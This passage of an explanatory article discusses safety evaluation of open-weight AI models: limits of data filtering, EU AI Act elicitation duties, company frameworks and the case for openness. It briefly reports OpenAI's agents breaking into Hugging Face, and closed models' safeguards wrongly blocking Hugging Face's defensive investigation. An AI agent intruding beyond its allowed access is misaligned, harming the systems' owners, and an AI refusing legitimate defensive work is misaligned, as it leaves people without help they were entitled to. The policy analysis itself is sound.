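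Filtering training data has clear limits. A user can supply the missing information through a search tool or in the prompt, and researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little visible effect on the model's biology scores. Filtering also seems better suited to rare facts about pathogens than to hacking, which draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

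### What laws and company policies require

The EU has the most developed legal duties. As Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and require providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Models that pose systemic risk aren't exempt from these obligations if their weights are open.

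The Code of Practice makes the duty more specific by requiring signatories to match the elicitation capabilities of the relevant misuse actors. For an open-weight model, this should mean fine-tuning it as skillfully as a serious attacker could. But matching one competent attacker is easier than matching the best result from hundreds of independent attempts, so a company could meet this standard by fine-tuning well in a single data format.

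According to Tse and colleagues, a downstream developer becomes a provider under the EU rules, with the legal duties that brings, if its changes significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that found a much better fine-tuning format might therefore have to evaluate the resulting model itself, though a criminal group would presumably ignore the rule.

The White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't so far cover open ones. A missed capability is hardest to correct in open models.

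Company policies vary widely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers fine-tuning by attackers when OpenAI plans to release the weights, but it doesn't specify how many formats or training methods are enough. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, though the company later helped write the stricter proposal.

### The case for openness

Releasing weights also has considerable benefits to weigh against these risks. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Users can also run open models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, and keep using them after a company would have retired them.

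A recent incident supports the argument that open weights help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks such arguments overstate the benefit, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disputes the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

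Open weights are close to essential for studying data formats. Researchers used them for most of the experiments on reasoning traces, chat templates and low-rank adapters, because they needed to control the training and inspect the results. If developers kept every capable model private, fewer outsiders could exploit a format that evaluators had missed, but outsiders would also be less able to find the format and report it.
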